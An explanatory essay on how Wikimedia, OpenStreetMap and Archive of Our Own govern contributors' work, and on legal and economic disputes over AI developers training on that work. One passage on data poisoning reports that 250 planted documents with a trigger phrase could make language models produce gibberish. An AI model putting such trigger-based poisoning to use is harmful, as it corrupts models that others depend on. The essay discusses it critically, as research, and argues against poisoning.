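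The bylaws mentioned voting until December 2020, when the board replaced "community voting" with a "Community and/or Affiliate nomination process". It also dropped a rule that trustees from the community and affiliates must always be a majority of the board, not counting Wales. After objections, it kept a narrower version that applies only when the board appoints a trustee of its own choosing.

Wales argued during the debate that the board lacked community representation and control, not professional expertise. He said he would support only a version that explicitly included community voting. The board nevertheless approved the changes unanimously, according to Kolbe and colleagues.

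There was a reasonable case for changing how the board chose its members. When the Wikimedia Foundation then asked volunteers how to fill the community seats, it noted that the existing processes had favoured people from North America and Western Europe. A simple election can leave Wikipedia's editors in Ghana or Indonesia with no trustee. But the board could have reserved seats for other regions and still promised a vote, and the new wording doesn't require it to do either.

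### The vote for a Global Council

The most serious attempt to give contributors binding power came in 2024. A committee had spent three years drafting a Movement Charter, a kind of constitution for Wikipedia, its sister projects and the organisations around them. The charter would have created a Global Council of 25 elected or selected members, which could later grow to 100.

According to *Wikimedia Movement Charter ratification vote underway* (Smallbones and HaeB, 2024), the council would have set strategy for the whole movement and directed how the foundation distributed money. The foundation's board would have stayed as it was, but the foundation was supposed to align its plans with the council's. An independent body would have settled disputes, in theory including those with the foundation.

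The charter needed 55% of the individual votes, 55% of the affiliates' votes and approval from the foundation's board. The official results are in an email that The Land (2024), a Wikipedia editor, forwarded with his comments.

| | Yes | No | Neutral | Yes, leaving out neutral votes | Yes, as a share of all valid votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,710 | 623 | 113 | 73.3% | 69.9% |
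| Affiliates | 93 | 18 | 18 | 83.8% | 72.1% |

Support in both groups easily passed the threshold, even counting the neutral votes. The charter failed because the board voted against it on July 8, the day before voting closed for the two groups. Mike Peel was the only trustee to dissent.

In *Wikimedia Foundation Board resolution and vote on the proposed Movement Charter*, the board's chair, Nataliia Tymkiv, gave the board's reasons. Since work on the strategy began in 2018, generative AI had arrived, governments had passed more rules for websites, and the foundation's income was growing more slowly. She accepted that the movement needed clearer roles, but wanted to define them through practical steps with deadlines rather than adopt the whole charter at once. Two trustees who had worked with the drafters also thought the charter's costs and risks outweighed its value, and couldn't see how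 its provisions would achieve its stated purposes.

The charter had serious gaps. It did not specify how long council members would serve and gave no clear way to remove them. Such details were in 14 supplementary documents that were not part of the vote and that the council could presumably change later. Some editors feared that the charter gave too much power to affiliates, many of which are small, informal groups.

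Wikimedia Australia abstained for similar reasons. It wanted a charter and thought power should no longer be so concentrated in the foundation, but it found the proposed council complex, bureaucratic and deliberately hard to change. It suggested approving the principles first and dealing with the council separately.

The Australians also objected to how the board handled the vote. The drafters had asked the board not to reveal its position before the other votes were in, but four days before voting opened, the two trustees published their recommendation to reject the charter. This may have led some people who disliked the text to vote no and others to vote yes in protest, so it is hard to know what the result would otherwise have been.

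Wikimedia Deutschland, the movement's German chapter and second-largest organisation, thought the charter was good enough to try. It complained that people from North America and Europe had always held most of the board's seats. The board itself had cited this fact in 2021 when it questioned its own elections. The imbalance makes it hard for the board to claim that it represents the world better than a council would, though it doesn't settle who should have power.

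The board's objections justified sending the text back to its authors, but not putting advisory bodies in place of a council that could bind the foundation, which is largely what happened. The board offered three experiments, on money, technology and support for affiliates. According to the Wikimedia Foundation (2025), the technology experiment produced an advisory council in October 2024, which chose to prioritise editing on mobile phones. It later formed two groups to advise the staff on how to present and test new features. Volunteers may get better software this way, but their influence still depends on the staff taking their advice.

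### Two candidates leave the ballot

Peel's seat was one of two community seats up for selection in 2025. Seventeen people applied, twelve met the requirements, and affiliates shortlisted six. In previous years the board had checked the winners' backgrounds after the vote. On August 21, six days before voting was due to start, the board announced it would check all six candidates first and postponed the vote to October.

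It was sensible to review candidates before the vote, because otherwise editors might elect someone the board then refused to seat. But the board adopted a new review policy on October 1 and published a ballot with only four names on October 3. The ballot left out Ravan Al-Taie, an Iraqi editor, and Lane Rasberry, a long-standing contributor to the English Wikipedia.

In its announcement, the Wikimedia Foundation (2025) said it had considered subjective qualities such as judgement and discretion, and that it needed a "strongly unified board" in difficult times. It gave no reasons for either removal. Two trustees told Soni (*The BoT bump*, 2025) that no organisation should discuss why it had turned down particular people. They denied that the board screened out dissenters and said it had always had members who criticised it.

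Some reasons became public anyway. In August the Jerusalem Post had reported on Al-Taie's social media posts about the Hamas attacks of October 2023 and the war in Gaza. Victoria Doronina, a trustee writing in a personal capacity, said some posts put the foundation's reputation at risk. Al-Taie replied that the article had distorted her words and mistranslated her Arabic.

Rasberry said the board had cited his lack of experience in collective decisions on the wikis, although he had been editing for more than 15 years. Doronina thought he intended to disclose confidential information as a trustee. He denied this and said he only wanted to make public information easier to find. The foundation then asked him not to publish its reasons, and he complied.

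Most of the detailed reporting comes from The Signpost. Rasberry is on its team but did not help write or edit these articles. The Wikipedian's *October Surprise* (2025) gives much the same timeline. It describes the board's worries about Al-Taie's posts as justified and the board's refusal to explain itself as the real mistake.

Rasberry pointed out a problem that even a perfectly open process would have. Candidates win votes by being active in community organisations, but the foundation regards that activity as a conflict of interest and makes the winners give it up. He had offered to leave The Signpost. A trustee who drops every connection with the volunteers may be more independent but has less reason to listen to them.

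More than 200 people and 20 organisations signed statements supporting one or both candidates, and many promised to boycott the vote. Turnout was still about the same as in earlier years. *Election cycles come and go* (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025) reported that voters chose Bobby Shabangu and Michał Buczyński. The votes decided which two of the four candidates got seats, but they couldn't show whether editors would have preferred Rasberry or Al-Taie, and voters had no way to reject all four. Wikimedia Deutschland suggested that the foundation stop calling the process an election.

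The board promised to reform the process and, on July 17, 2026, proposed new rules on who could stand. *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* (Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them. Candidates would have to speak fluent English and have an account at least four years old. They would also need two years' experience, within the last six, in a listed position, such as a seat on the governing board of an organisation at least a tenth of the foundation's size, a seat on an affiliate's board or a Wikimedia committee, or one of certain senior roles on a wiki.

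Ordinary editors could not have stood for trustee under the rule. Administrators, whom editors elect and trust to ban people and delete pages, would not have qualified on that basis alone. The qualifying roles included bureaucrat, held by a small group whose main job is to appoint administrators. One editor said he would now support almost any active administrator who wanted to become a bureaucrat. Kolbe replied that becoming one was much easier on some of the smaller wikis, so the rule might have produced trustees whose senior titles came from wikis with little activity.

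The board had not settled on final rules by late August 2026. In the last development that Kolbe and HaeB (2026) describe in *Union process progresses, unanswered questions about Littler Mendelson remain*, Maciej Nadzikiewicz, the trustee now in charge of the subject, wrote on July 31 that the proposal "needs more work". Editors sometimes persuade the board to reconsider, as they did here, but the board does not need their consent to adopt final rules.

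### Selling fast access to free text

Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's paid data service, shows how a non-profit handles money from AI developers. In January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers, in addition to Google. In 2025 Wikimedia Enterprise mentioned smaller customers, including the search engine Ecosia and Pleias, a French company that trains language models on open data.

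In the year to June 2025, Wikimedia Enterprise took in $8.3 million, two and a half times as much as the year before, and spent $4.4 million. This was its first full year of profit, and it has now repaid the foundation's investment. Its revenue from all customers made up 4% of the foundation's revenue and was about a seventh of what Google alone reportedly pays Reddit. One reason for the gap is that Reddit can refuse to sell its text to a company, while anyone can download Wikipedia for free.

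The foundation keeps the $3.9 million surplus and spends it, along with its donations, on servers, staff, grants and other expenses. At Reddit, the same money would belong to a company whose shareholders hope to profit from it. The ban on distributing profit therefore matters, although editors have no vote on how the foundation spends the money.

Editors didn't vote on whether to start the service either. The foundation created it through a subsidiary, under the authority of the foundation's board. It didn't legally need the editors' permission, since the licence allows anyone to sell the text. Editors discussed the plan at length on the wikis, and some disliked the idea of serving big technology companies. The board responded by setting its own limits, including a promise to keep commercial income below 30% of the total.

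That limit may matter more in future. The Wikimedia Foundation plans to keep increasing income from the service in 2026–27, partly because fewer people now visit the site, where it asks for donations. A charity that gets 4% of its money from AI developers and similar customers can risk annoying them, but it would have to be more careful if the share rose to 25%, even though nobody would be taking a profit.

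### Mappers who can dismiss their board

The OpenStreetMap Foundation also holds a community's work under an open licence, but it has voting members, who elect the whole board, usually a few seats each year. Membership costs £15 a year, and people who have mapped on at least 42 days in the past year can join free. Because the foundation is a British company, its full members also have rights under company law. A simple majority of those voting can dismiss a director, and 75% can change the foundation's constitution.

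Open membership is risky because somebody can buy memberships in bulk. In November 2018, shortly before a board election, about 100 employees of GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company that did mapping work, joined the foundation on a single day. A hundred votes were a lot in a foundation with about a thousand members. The volunteers who managed membership investigated and concluded that somebody had organised the sign-ups.

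As a safeguard, members must now belong for 90 days before they can vote, so a company can't sign up its staff just before a close election. The board also has term limits. Companies can support the foundation as corporate members, but the advisory board they join can't give orders to the directors.

The voting system helps too. Members rank the candidates, and a candidate who reaches a quota wins a seat. Votes that a winner doesn't need, and votes for candidates who have dropped out, pass to the next name on each ballot. With V votes for s seats, the quota is

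Q = V / (s + 1), rounded down, + 1

Suppose 600 people vote for three seats, and 100 of them work for one company and support the same three candidates. The other 500 choose among 20 other candidates. If everybody had three votes and the 500 spread theirs evenly, each of their candidates would get 75 votes. The company's three would get 100 each and win every seat. With ranked voting, the quota for a seat is 151 votes. The company's 100 voters are too few to reach it, while the other 500 are enough for three quotas, so they win all three seats as long as they rank all of their own candidates above the company's.

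A company with more than a quarter of the votes would still be sure of one seat. A mapping firm with a thousand employees could probably get that many votes over time. Mappers remain alert to the problem. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Foundation/AGM2026/Election to Board/Answers and manifestos* (2026) records two official questions for the candidates in that year's election, based on suggestions from the community. One was about organised mapping, in which a company or charity directs a group of people to work on the map. Members had two weeks to discuss the answers before voting opened on October 10.

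OpenStreetMap's contributors also have a binding vote on its licence, which is very rare. The map once used the same Creative Commons licence as Wikipedia. The foundation wanted one designed for databases, and its members backed the change in 2009. The foundation then had to ask every mapper for permission, and in 2012 it deleted the work of those who refused or never replied, so others had to draw those roads again.

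The terms that mappers accepted at that time let the foundation change the licence again without asking each of them individually. The new licence must be free and open. The foundation's members must choose it in a vote, and two-thirds of the active contributors who vote must approve it. An active contributor is someone who has edited in at least three of the last twelve months and answers an email within three weeks, whether or not they belong to the foundation. The board therefore can't offer the map to an AI developer on closed terms, even if the members agree.

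### Fan fiction and the scraped archive

The Organization for Transformative Works grew out of fans' objections to FanLib, a company that in 2007 invited people to post fan fiction on a site that would earn money from advertising. Many fans, who had been running their own archives for years, resented the idea that outsiders would profit from their stories. The novelist Naomi Novik proposed that they build an archive of their own, and Archive of Our Own opened to the public in 2009.

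Anyone who donates at least $10 becomes a member for a year and can vote for the board. Someone who has written a million words but donated nothing can't vote. Most people can afford $10, but basing the vote on money is still odd for an archive that exists because of unpaid writing.

But the vote is binding. In 2015 members elected two new directors to a board that many volunteers distrusted. The old directors considered filling a vacant seat with a candidate who had just lost. After an outcry, all the old directors resigned, and the two newcomers had to rebuild the board. Rasberry's supporters had no comparable way to remove Wikimedia's trustees.

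The stories have no open licence. Authors keep their copyright, give the organisation permission to host their work, and can delete it. They therefore have more individual control than Wikipedia's editors, who can't withdraw an article once it is published. But a group that left after a dispute with the board couldn't take the archive with it. It could copy the open-source software, but would need each author's permission to copy the stories.

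In spring 2025 somebody copied about 12.6 million stories from the archive and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a website where AI developers share models and data. The organisation sent a copyright complaint, and Hugging Face disabled the dataset. The uploader disputed the complaint and tried to post copies elsewhere. The organisation had already limited how fast programs could fetch pages and asked Common Crawl not to crawl the site. It advised worried authors to restrict their stories to people with accounts, because the scraper had not been able to reach restricted stories. Many did, and lost readers who weren't logged in.

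The members' vote gave the writers little protection here because the threat came from outside. The host helped because it had no reason to sell the stories itself and had lawyers willing to act for people who write under pseudonyms. Even so, nobody could recover the copies that others had downloaded.

### What each form lets contributors decide

All three non-profits leave much of the daily running of their sites to volunteers. They differ more on platform-wide policy and on what happens to the assets.

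| | Rules inside a community | Platform-wide policy | Sale, closure and licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia | Editors decide | The foundation decides; contributors advise it | The board decides, but can't withdraw the open licence |
| OpenStreetMap | Mappers mostly decide | Members elect the board | Members can replace the board; a new licence also needs two-thirds of active contributors |
| Archive of Our Own | Volunteers write and apply the rules; authors control their own stories | Donors elect the board | Donors elect the board; authors keep their copyright |

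Wikinews shows what the third column means for Wikimedia. Volunteers had written this news site since 2004, and in late 2025 it still had just over 700 active editors in 31 languages. A board task force consulted them and recommended closing it. In March 2026 one contributor complained that people no longer knew whether they were building the project or looking after it until it shut. The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) announced that the board had approved the closure. The editors couldn't prevent this. The plan was to preserve the articles, though, and the licence lets anyone use them to start a new site.

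A trust is therefore good at preventing a host from taking volunteers' work and selling it for private gain. It does much less to stop a host from ending a project, spending money badly or choosing its own successors. Contributors need votes for that, and OpenStreetMap combines them with an open licence and a ban on distributing profit. It is a far smaller organisation than Wikimedia, with less money to fight over, and most mappers never join it. But turnout at Wikimedia is low too. Only 2,451 of the hundreds of thousands of people who edit voted on the charter, and a board could fairly doubt whether they spoke for the rest.

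Wikimedia could address that doubt by requiring a minimum turnout or reserving seats for regions with few voters. American law allows a charity to have voting members, as the Organization for Transformative Works does. The foundation could restore the membership it abolished in 2006 by amending its bylaws, which only the board can do.

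## The dispute over whether AI training creates a debt to contributors

Even if Wikipedia's editors could elect the whole Wikimedia board, they would have no say over the AI developers that download the encyclopedia for free. Some economists and computer scientists therefore want contributors to bargain directly with those developers, as workers who supply something valuable. Others think developers owe nothing for learning from text that people published for anyone to read.

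### Data as work

In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier used the example of translation software, which relies on sentences that people have already translated. Translators therefore keep supplying it with translations while it reduces demand for their services. Lanier wanted the software's owners to send a small payment to everyone whose work it drew on.

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by Lanier, Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Glen Weyl and two co-authors, argues that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of free services that belongs to whoever collects it. If data counted as labour, the people who produce it would have a claim to be paid. Payment might also lead them to produce better data, since people have little reason to label a photo carefully if they aren't paid.

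*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) counts liking, clicking, rating and posting as data labour. Writing a long answer on AskHistorians is plainly work, but few people would say the same of a click, so the theory of data labour fits volunteer communities better than it fits most of the internet. However, small payments might discourage the people who write those answers.

A single contributor has almost no bargaining power, because removing one person's text hardly changes a model. Suppose, in an invented example, that each tenfold increase in the number of contributors adds $10 million to a model's value. With n contributors it is worth

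V(n) = 10 × log₁₀(n) million dollars

and a million contributors make it worth $60 million.

| Contributors who withdraw their text | Loss to the developer |
|---|---|
| One | about $4 |
| Half | about $3 million |
| 90% | $10 million |
| 99% | $20 million |
| All but one | $60 million |

A developer who bargained with people one at a time would pay each at most $4, or a little over $4 million in total. A body that could withdraw everyone's text could ask for up to $60 million. This is why Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner called for data unions in *Radical Markets* (2018). But a union of half the contributors could threaten only 5% of the model's value, so a union would need nearly everyone to join.

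American competition law might also make it hard for contributors to bargain collectively. It lets employees bargain together over pay, but generally treats an agreement on prices among independent sellers as a cartel.

### Withholding data, spoiling it or giving it to a rival

Vincent and colleagues use the term "data leverage" for the influence people have over companies that depend on their data. The simplest way to use it is a data strike, in which people stop supplying data or delete what they have already supplied. An Amazon customer, for example, could keep shopping but stop writing reviews.

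Deleting old data only works if the company also retrains or deletes its models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made one company delete customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Contributors to Reddit and Stack Overflow can't revoke their licences, so for the most part they can withhold only future contributions.

People can also supply misleading data, which computer scientists call data poisoning. Some Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, have given the apps false information about when they were available. Poisoning may need very few participants. Vincent and colleagues cite experiments in which altering less than 1% of the training data changed how a model classified things. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents could make language models of several sizes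 produce gibberish, but only when a prompt contained a particular trigger phrase, so the documents did not make the models worse in general.

Poisoning is a bad tactic for a volunteer community. A false drug dose on Wikipedia would mislead readers long before it affected a model, and other volunteers would have to find and remove it. Poisoning may also be illegal, and developers can leave out any false data they detect.

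The mildest option is for contributors to give data to a competitor whose conduct they prefer, which Vincent and colleagues call conscious data contribution. Their examples include the Reddit users who moved to rival sites such as Voat in 2015. Contributors can do this without giving up the original service. But Wikipedia's editors can't use their articles to favour one developer over another, because their licence already makes the text available to every developer.

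### How large a strike would have to be

Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated strikes against recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They deleted some users' data, retrained the system and measured how many good suggestions it still made. The strikers kept using the system as guests with no history. A moderately sized strike reduced accuracy to the level of the best systems of 1999.

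A later paper by two of the same researchers describes a strike by 30–50% of users as moderate. For Netflix, 30% of users would be about 55 million people, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*. The strikers also bore part of the damage because they no longer got personal recommendations. A strike against a language model would have to work mainly by making its answers worse for everyone else.

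The later paper, *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021), suggests that this would be hard. Vincent and Hecht simulated a large company with everyone's data and a small rival with very little. The tasks were recommending films and Pinterest content, and classifying images and text. When 20% of users gave their data to the rival, it got at least 80% of the way to the best possible performance on every task.

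Vincent and Hecht point out that a large company that loses 80% of its users' data is in the same position as a small company that has only 20% as much data to begin with. Either could still get at least 80% of the benefit of the full dataset. This is encouraging for people who want to help a rival by giving it their data, but discouraging for strikers who withhold theirs.

Neither paper simulated a large language model, which is trained on many sites at once. If every Reddit user stopped posting, AI developers would still have two decades of archives and the rest of the web. A strike would do more harm to a model's knowledge of new subjects. If the few hundred people who understood a new programming tool well refused to answer questions about it in public, AI developers would have trouble replacing them.

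It is also uncertain how many people would join a strike. Hanlin Li's *Democratizing Power in Tech* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which 30% of 398 American internet users said they had stopped or changed their use of at least one of five large technology companies in protest. An exploratory survey two years earlier found 9%. The 30% looks like enough for a moderate strike, but it covers five companies and includes people who had only installed an ad blocker. People who were interested in protesting but hadn't started often cited the lack of an alternative product as an obstacle.

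Users who strike against a platform may want something other than pay. Casilli (2018), in *Why Facebook users’ “strikes” don’t work (and how can we fix them)?*, reproduces a list of demands to Facebook that included monthly audits and raising the minimum age from 13 to 16. He also recalls a 2009 user strike at Tuenti, a Spanish social network, over its terms of service.

### Cooperatives, trusts and collective licences

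A data cooperative would negotiate with companies on its members' behalf. Katrina Ligett and Kobbi Nissim proposed one kind, and *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022) describes how it might coordinate a boycott. The cooperative would label websites according to its members' standards, and a search program would use the labels to re-rank results. Members would then visit offending sites less often, without organising a new protest each time.

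MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store health data and decide which research projects may use it. It shows that a cooperative can work for medical records, which researchers can't get without the patient's help. Forum posts are already public, so a cooperative of forum users would have much less to withhold.

In a data trust, a trustee manages rights over data and has a legal duty to act in the interests of the people the data concerns. Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed in 2019 that people should be able to choose among several trusts, since some would want strict privacy and others would happily support research. The best-known attempt, by Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs, was instead meant to oversee data from a new district in Toronto. Many residents distrusted the planned trust because the company had designed it. Sidewalk Labs dropped the trust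 in 2019 and the whole project in 2020.

Collective licensing has a much longer record, mainly in music. Songwriters authorise a society to act for them, and it sells radio stations a single licence for all its members' songs. The society deducts its costs and divides the rest among them according to what the stations played. In 2025 the Swedish society STIM began offering a similar licence to companies that train AI on music.

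Forum contributors would struggle to copy this. Reddit's users have already given it a licence that it can pass on, so a developer could ignore the contributors' society and license the same posts from Reddit. The society would also have to find millions of people who use pseudonyms and send each of them a tiny sum. Extended collective licensing, used in Nordic countries, is a partial answer because it lets a society also license the work of people who never joined, unless they opt out.

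Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched in 2025 with Reddit among its supporters, lets a website publish the terms on which AI developers may use its pages. An associated collective works like a licensing society and negotiates for the sites that join. It mostly represents the sites that host content, and the people who wrote the pages get a share only if the site decides to pay them.

### Three projects that collect data for AI

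Volunteers for Common Voice, a speech project Mozilla began in 2017, record themselves in more than 100 languages and check one another's recordings. The project has been most useful for languages that companies neglected, such as Kinyarwanda, in which volunteers have recorded over 2,000 hours. Mozilla releases the recordings without copyright restrictions, so a university in Kigali and a large American company can use them on the same terms.

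Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five iwi (tribes). In 2018 it held a competition in which about 2,500 people read some 200,000 phrases aloud. This produced more than 300 hours of recordings in ten days, enough to build speech recognition for the Māori language. Te Hiku calls itself a guardian of the data rather than its owner. It refuses to release the recordings openly, and its licence requires that any benefit from their use go to Māori people. It also turned down a company's offer to pay for Māori recordings.

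Guardianship gave Te Hiku control over its own recordings but not over every recording of the language. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recognition model it released in 2022, on data that included about 1,400 hours of audio from the web labelled as Māori. Te Hiku's staff objected that nobody had asked Māori speakers. A community can govern its own data well, but a developer may still get similar data elsewhere.

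LMArena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, on a scale similar to the one for chess players. If one model's rating is d points above another's, the chance that a voter prefers it is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Developers advertise their rank, and the votes also tell them what people like.

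LMArena's founders turned the project into a company in 2025, and by January 2026 investors valued it at $1.7 billion. The people who cast the votes got no shares, though they did get free use of models that normally cost money, and the company has published some of the data for researchers. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, estimated that Google and OpenAI each received roughly a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights received about 30% combined. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis.

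| | Who decides how the data may be used | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | Mozilla, which lets anyone use it | Speakers of neglected languages, and any company that wants speech data |
| Te Hiku Media | A broadcaster that belongs to five iwi | Māori speakers, under the terms of its licence |
| LMArena | The company | Its shareholders, AI developers, and visitors who use the models for free |

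LMArena's voters knew that their votes would help rank AI models, but this didn't protect them when the academic project made other people rich. Te Hiku's speakers were better protected because their iwi already had an organisation that could refuse an offer.

### The case for letting anyone learn from public text

On one view, AI training creates no debt to contributors because it leaves their posts available to everyone else. Someone who fixes a boiler with the help of a Reddit post owes its author nothing, except perhaps thanks. By the same reasoning, the author has no more claim on the owner of a model trained on the post than on a plumber who read it.

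Copyright traditionally supports the view that AI training creates no debt, because it protects an author's wording but leaves facts and ideas free. Wikipedia couldn't exist without that freedom. Its editors read newspapers and books, many of them under copyright, and summarise what they learned without paying anyone. A rule requiring a licence to learn from a text could easily restrict these volunteers too, even though it was meant to help them.

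Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), by the technology writer Mike Masnick, argues that search engines and archives also depend on being able to copy and build on public pages. Masnick accepts that scrapers can burden a website and thinks it is reasonable to look for ways to deal with them. But he objects to using copyright law to make everyone pay for access, particularly when the company collecting the money didn't write the text.

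Payment also favours large organisations. Google can afford to pay Reddit for its content, but a university or a start-up can't. A small wiki has no lawyers to negotiate a deal, and no developer would bother to offer it one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, similarly argues against requiring licences for AI training because only the largest developers could buy enough of them.

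Some evidence suggests that closing sites to AI developers also shuts out other people. In August 2025 Reddit stopped the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages, saying that AI companies had been taking Reddit's content from the archive. Historians lost a record of what people said on Reddit because of a dispute they had no part in. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that more than a quarter of the text from the most important sources in a widely used research corpus had come under full restrictions on crawling within about a year.

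This case wrongly treats a website as a finished supply of text. Copying a Wikipedia article doesn't use it up, but someone still has to update it, and the host has to pay to serve the crawlers. A developer that keeps collecting new text has an interest in the community's survival, even if it owes nothing for any particular sentence. This is a better argument for supporting the community than for paying its members for each post.

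In 2025 Creative Commons, which wrote the licences that Wikipedia and Stack Overflow use, proposed a compromise called CC signals. The signals would let people publish data openly while asking AI developers for something in return, such as credit, money, help maintaining the collection, or the open release of their models. Creative Commons intended the signals to work largely through shared norms, so a developer could ignore them.

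Nicholas Vincent, a co-author of the work on data strikes, also wants to combine bargaining with open knowledge. He supports clear rules that would let groups of creators negotiate over their data, but thinks it should still be easy for communities to give their work away if they prefer. He also suggests that certain kinds of content might be free for training by default, and that deals like Wikimedia Enterprise could help fund the commons. He admits that these aims conflict, because text that one group shares freely can weaken another group's bargaining power. If Wikipedia explains a subject for free, a union of experts on that subject can't charge much for explaining it again.

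Vincent thinks AI developers might accept such rules out of self-interest, since they too sell text that others can copy. In a hypothetical example, a developer stands to lose $5 billion in contracts to a competitor that has trained a cheaper model on the developer's outputs. The developer would benefit from rules that protected its outputs, even if they also required it to pay $3 billion for its own training data. But, as Vincent recognises, the developer would do better still with an exemption for itself, which it could probably afford to lobby for.

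### Why the host brings the case

Reddit's users normally keep the copyright in their posts, and under American law a host with only a non-exclusive licence can't sue for infringement. Reddit has therefore had to find other grounds for suing companies that take its users' posts without paying.

Reddit sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in a California state court in June 2025. According to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026), the claims include breach of Reddit's user agreement, interference with its servers and unjust enrichment, which means profiting unfairly at someone else's expense. Anthropic moved the case to a federal court, arguing that it was about copyright. In March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court. She held that Reddit's claims concerned how Anthropic had gained access,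 what it had told Reddit and whether it had respected promises to users about their privacy.

The ruling decided only which court would hear the case. Thompson wrote that Anthropic was bound by the user agreement, but as Rijo points out, she was relying on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. The choice of court still matters, because fair use is a defence to a copyright claim but not to a breach of contract claim. If Reddit wins, a host could use its terms of service to charge for copying that copyright law allows for free.

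Reddit's other suit concerns posts that appeared in Google's search results. In its October 2025 complaint, Reddit (2025) accused SerpApi and two other scraping companies of collecting, in two weeks, almost three billion pages of results containing its content. It also sued Perplexity, an AI search company that used such data. Reddit said it set a trap by publishing a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's service soon repeated the post.

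Reddit relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The lock in this case was SearchGuard, Google's system for telling human visitors from bots. Perplexity replied that Reddit didn't own the copyright in the "vast majority" of the content (Weld, 2026, *Perplexity Pushes Bid To Toss Reddit Data-Scraping Claims*). SerpApi's founder sided with the users in a statement, describing Reddit as the work of people who had posted "publicly, freely, and in good faith" (PR Newswire, 2026), but SerpApi sells the results it scrapes and doesn't pay those people either.

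On July 31, 2026, a New York federal court let most of the case continue. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Act allows "any person injured" to sue, so Reddit didn't have to own the copyright in every post. The court accepted that Reddit might have lost licensing income, because Perplexity had no reason to buy content that SerpApi could get for it. Reddit also owns the copyright in tens of thousands of its own posts and comments.

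The court also gave weight to Reddit's promises to its users. People can delete what they wrote about an addiction or a miscarriage, and scraping undermines that protection. Contributors' interests therefore helped Reddit bring the suit, but any damages would go to the company. The case was still going on in November 2026, when Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit* reported that Perplexity had dropped its chosen law firm after Reddit objected.

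Google also sued SerpApi, with much less success than Reddit. A California judge dismissed its claim over ordinary search results in July 2026 and the rest of the case on November 9, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). One problem, according to Techdirt's *Reddit stories*, was that Google hadn't shown that it ran SearchGuard with the copyright owners' authority. The New York court thought Reddit had done better because Reddit described specific terms in its agreement with Google.

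*Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing*, a lawyer's note on the case from internetcases, concludes that detailed licensing deals may put a business in a stronger position to sue. This seems to justify Masnick's worry about tolls, since a host that already sells its data gets better legal protection than one that has never sold any.

Hosts that rely on robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore, have even less protection. Sookman (2025) reports in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* that a New York judge refused in December 2025 to treat ignoring the file as bypassing an access control.

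Of the claims in these cases, unjust enrichment is the closest to a legal debt for using someone's work, but courts have mostly rejected it. The judge in the Ziff Davis case held that federal copyright law overrides such claims about AI training, and the court in the SerpApi case dismissed Reddit's claim for the same reason. Thompson had earlier taken the opposite view of Reddit's claim against Anthropic, so the argument survives for now in California's state courts.

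### Fair use and the $1.5 billion settlement

Contributors who own the copyright in their posts could sue an AI developer for infringement if it copied the posts without a licence. The developer would probably argue fair use, which American courts assess by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original.

Two California judges ruled for AI developers in June 2025. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence that it harmed the market for their books. He added that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model could flood the market with competing books.

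In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS, a start-up that had used summaries of court cases from the legal database Westlaw to build a rival search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court specified that the case was not about generative AI. Lawyers still expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases.

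Chhabria's argument about competing books would be hard for volunteers to use. A chatbot that answers programming questions competes with Stack Overflow, but the people who wrote the answers never sold them and so lost no sales. Both California judges also refused to count lost licence fees for training as a harm, because otherwise any author could defeat fair use by offering to sell a licence.

Anthropic nevertheless agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion over the pirated books. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reported that a judge gave final approval in July 2026, with about $101.5 million going to the lawyers. The settlement covered nearly half a million books, at roughly $3,000 each before fees. Anthropic paid for how it had obtained the books, since Alsup had already ruled that training on them was lawful.

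The settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, mostly soon after publication. An American author must register a work before suing over it, and must register early to claim the large fixed damages that made this case so dangerous for Anthropic. Registration costs at least $45, which makes sense for a novel but not for a forum comment. Forum posts are also public, so a developer rarely needs a pirate library to get them.

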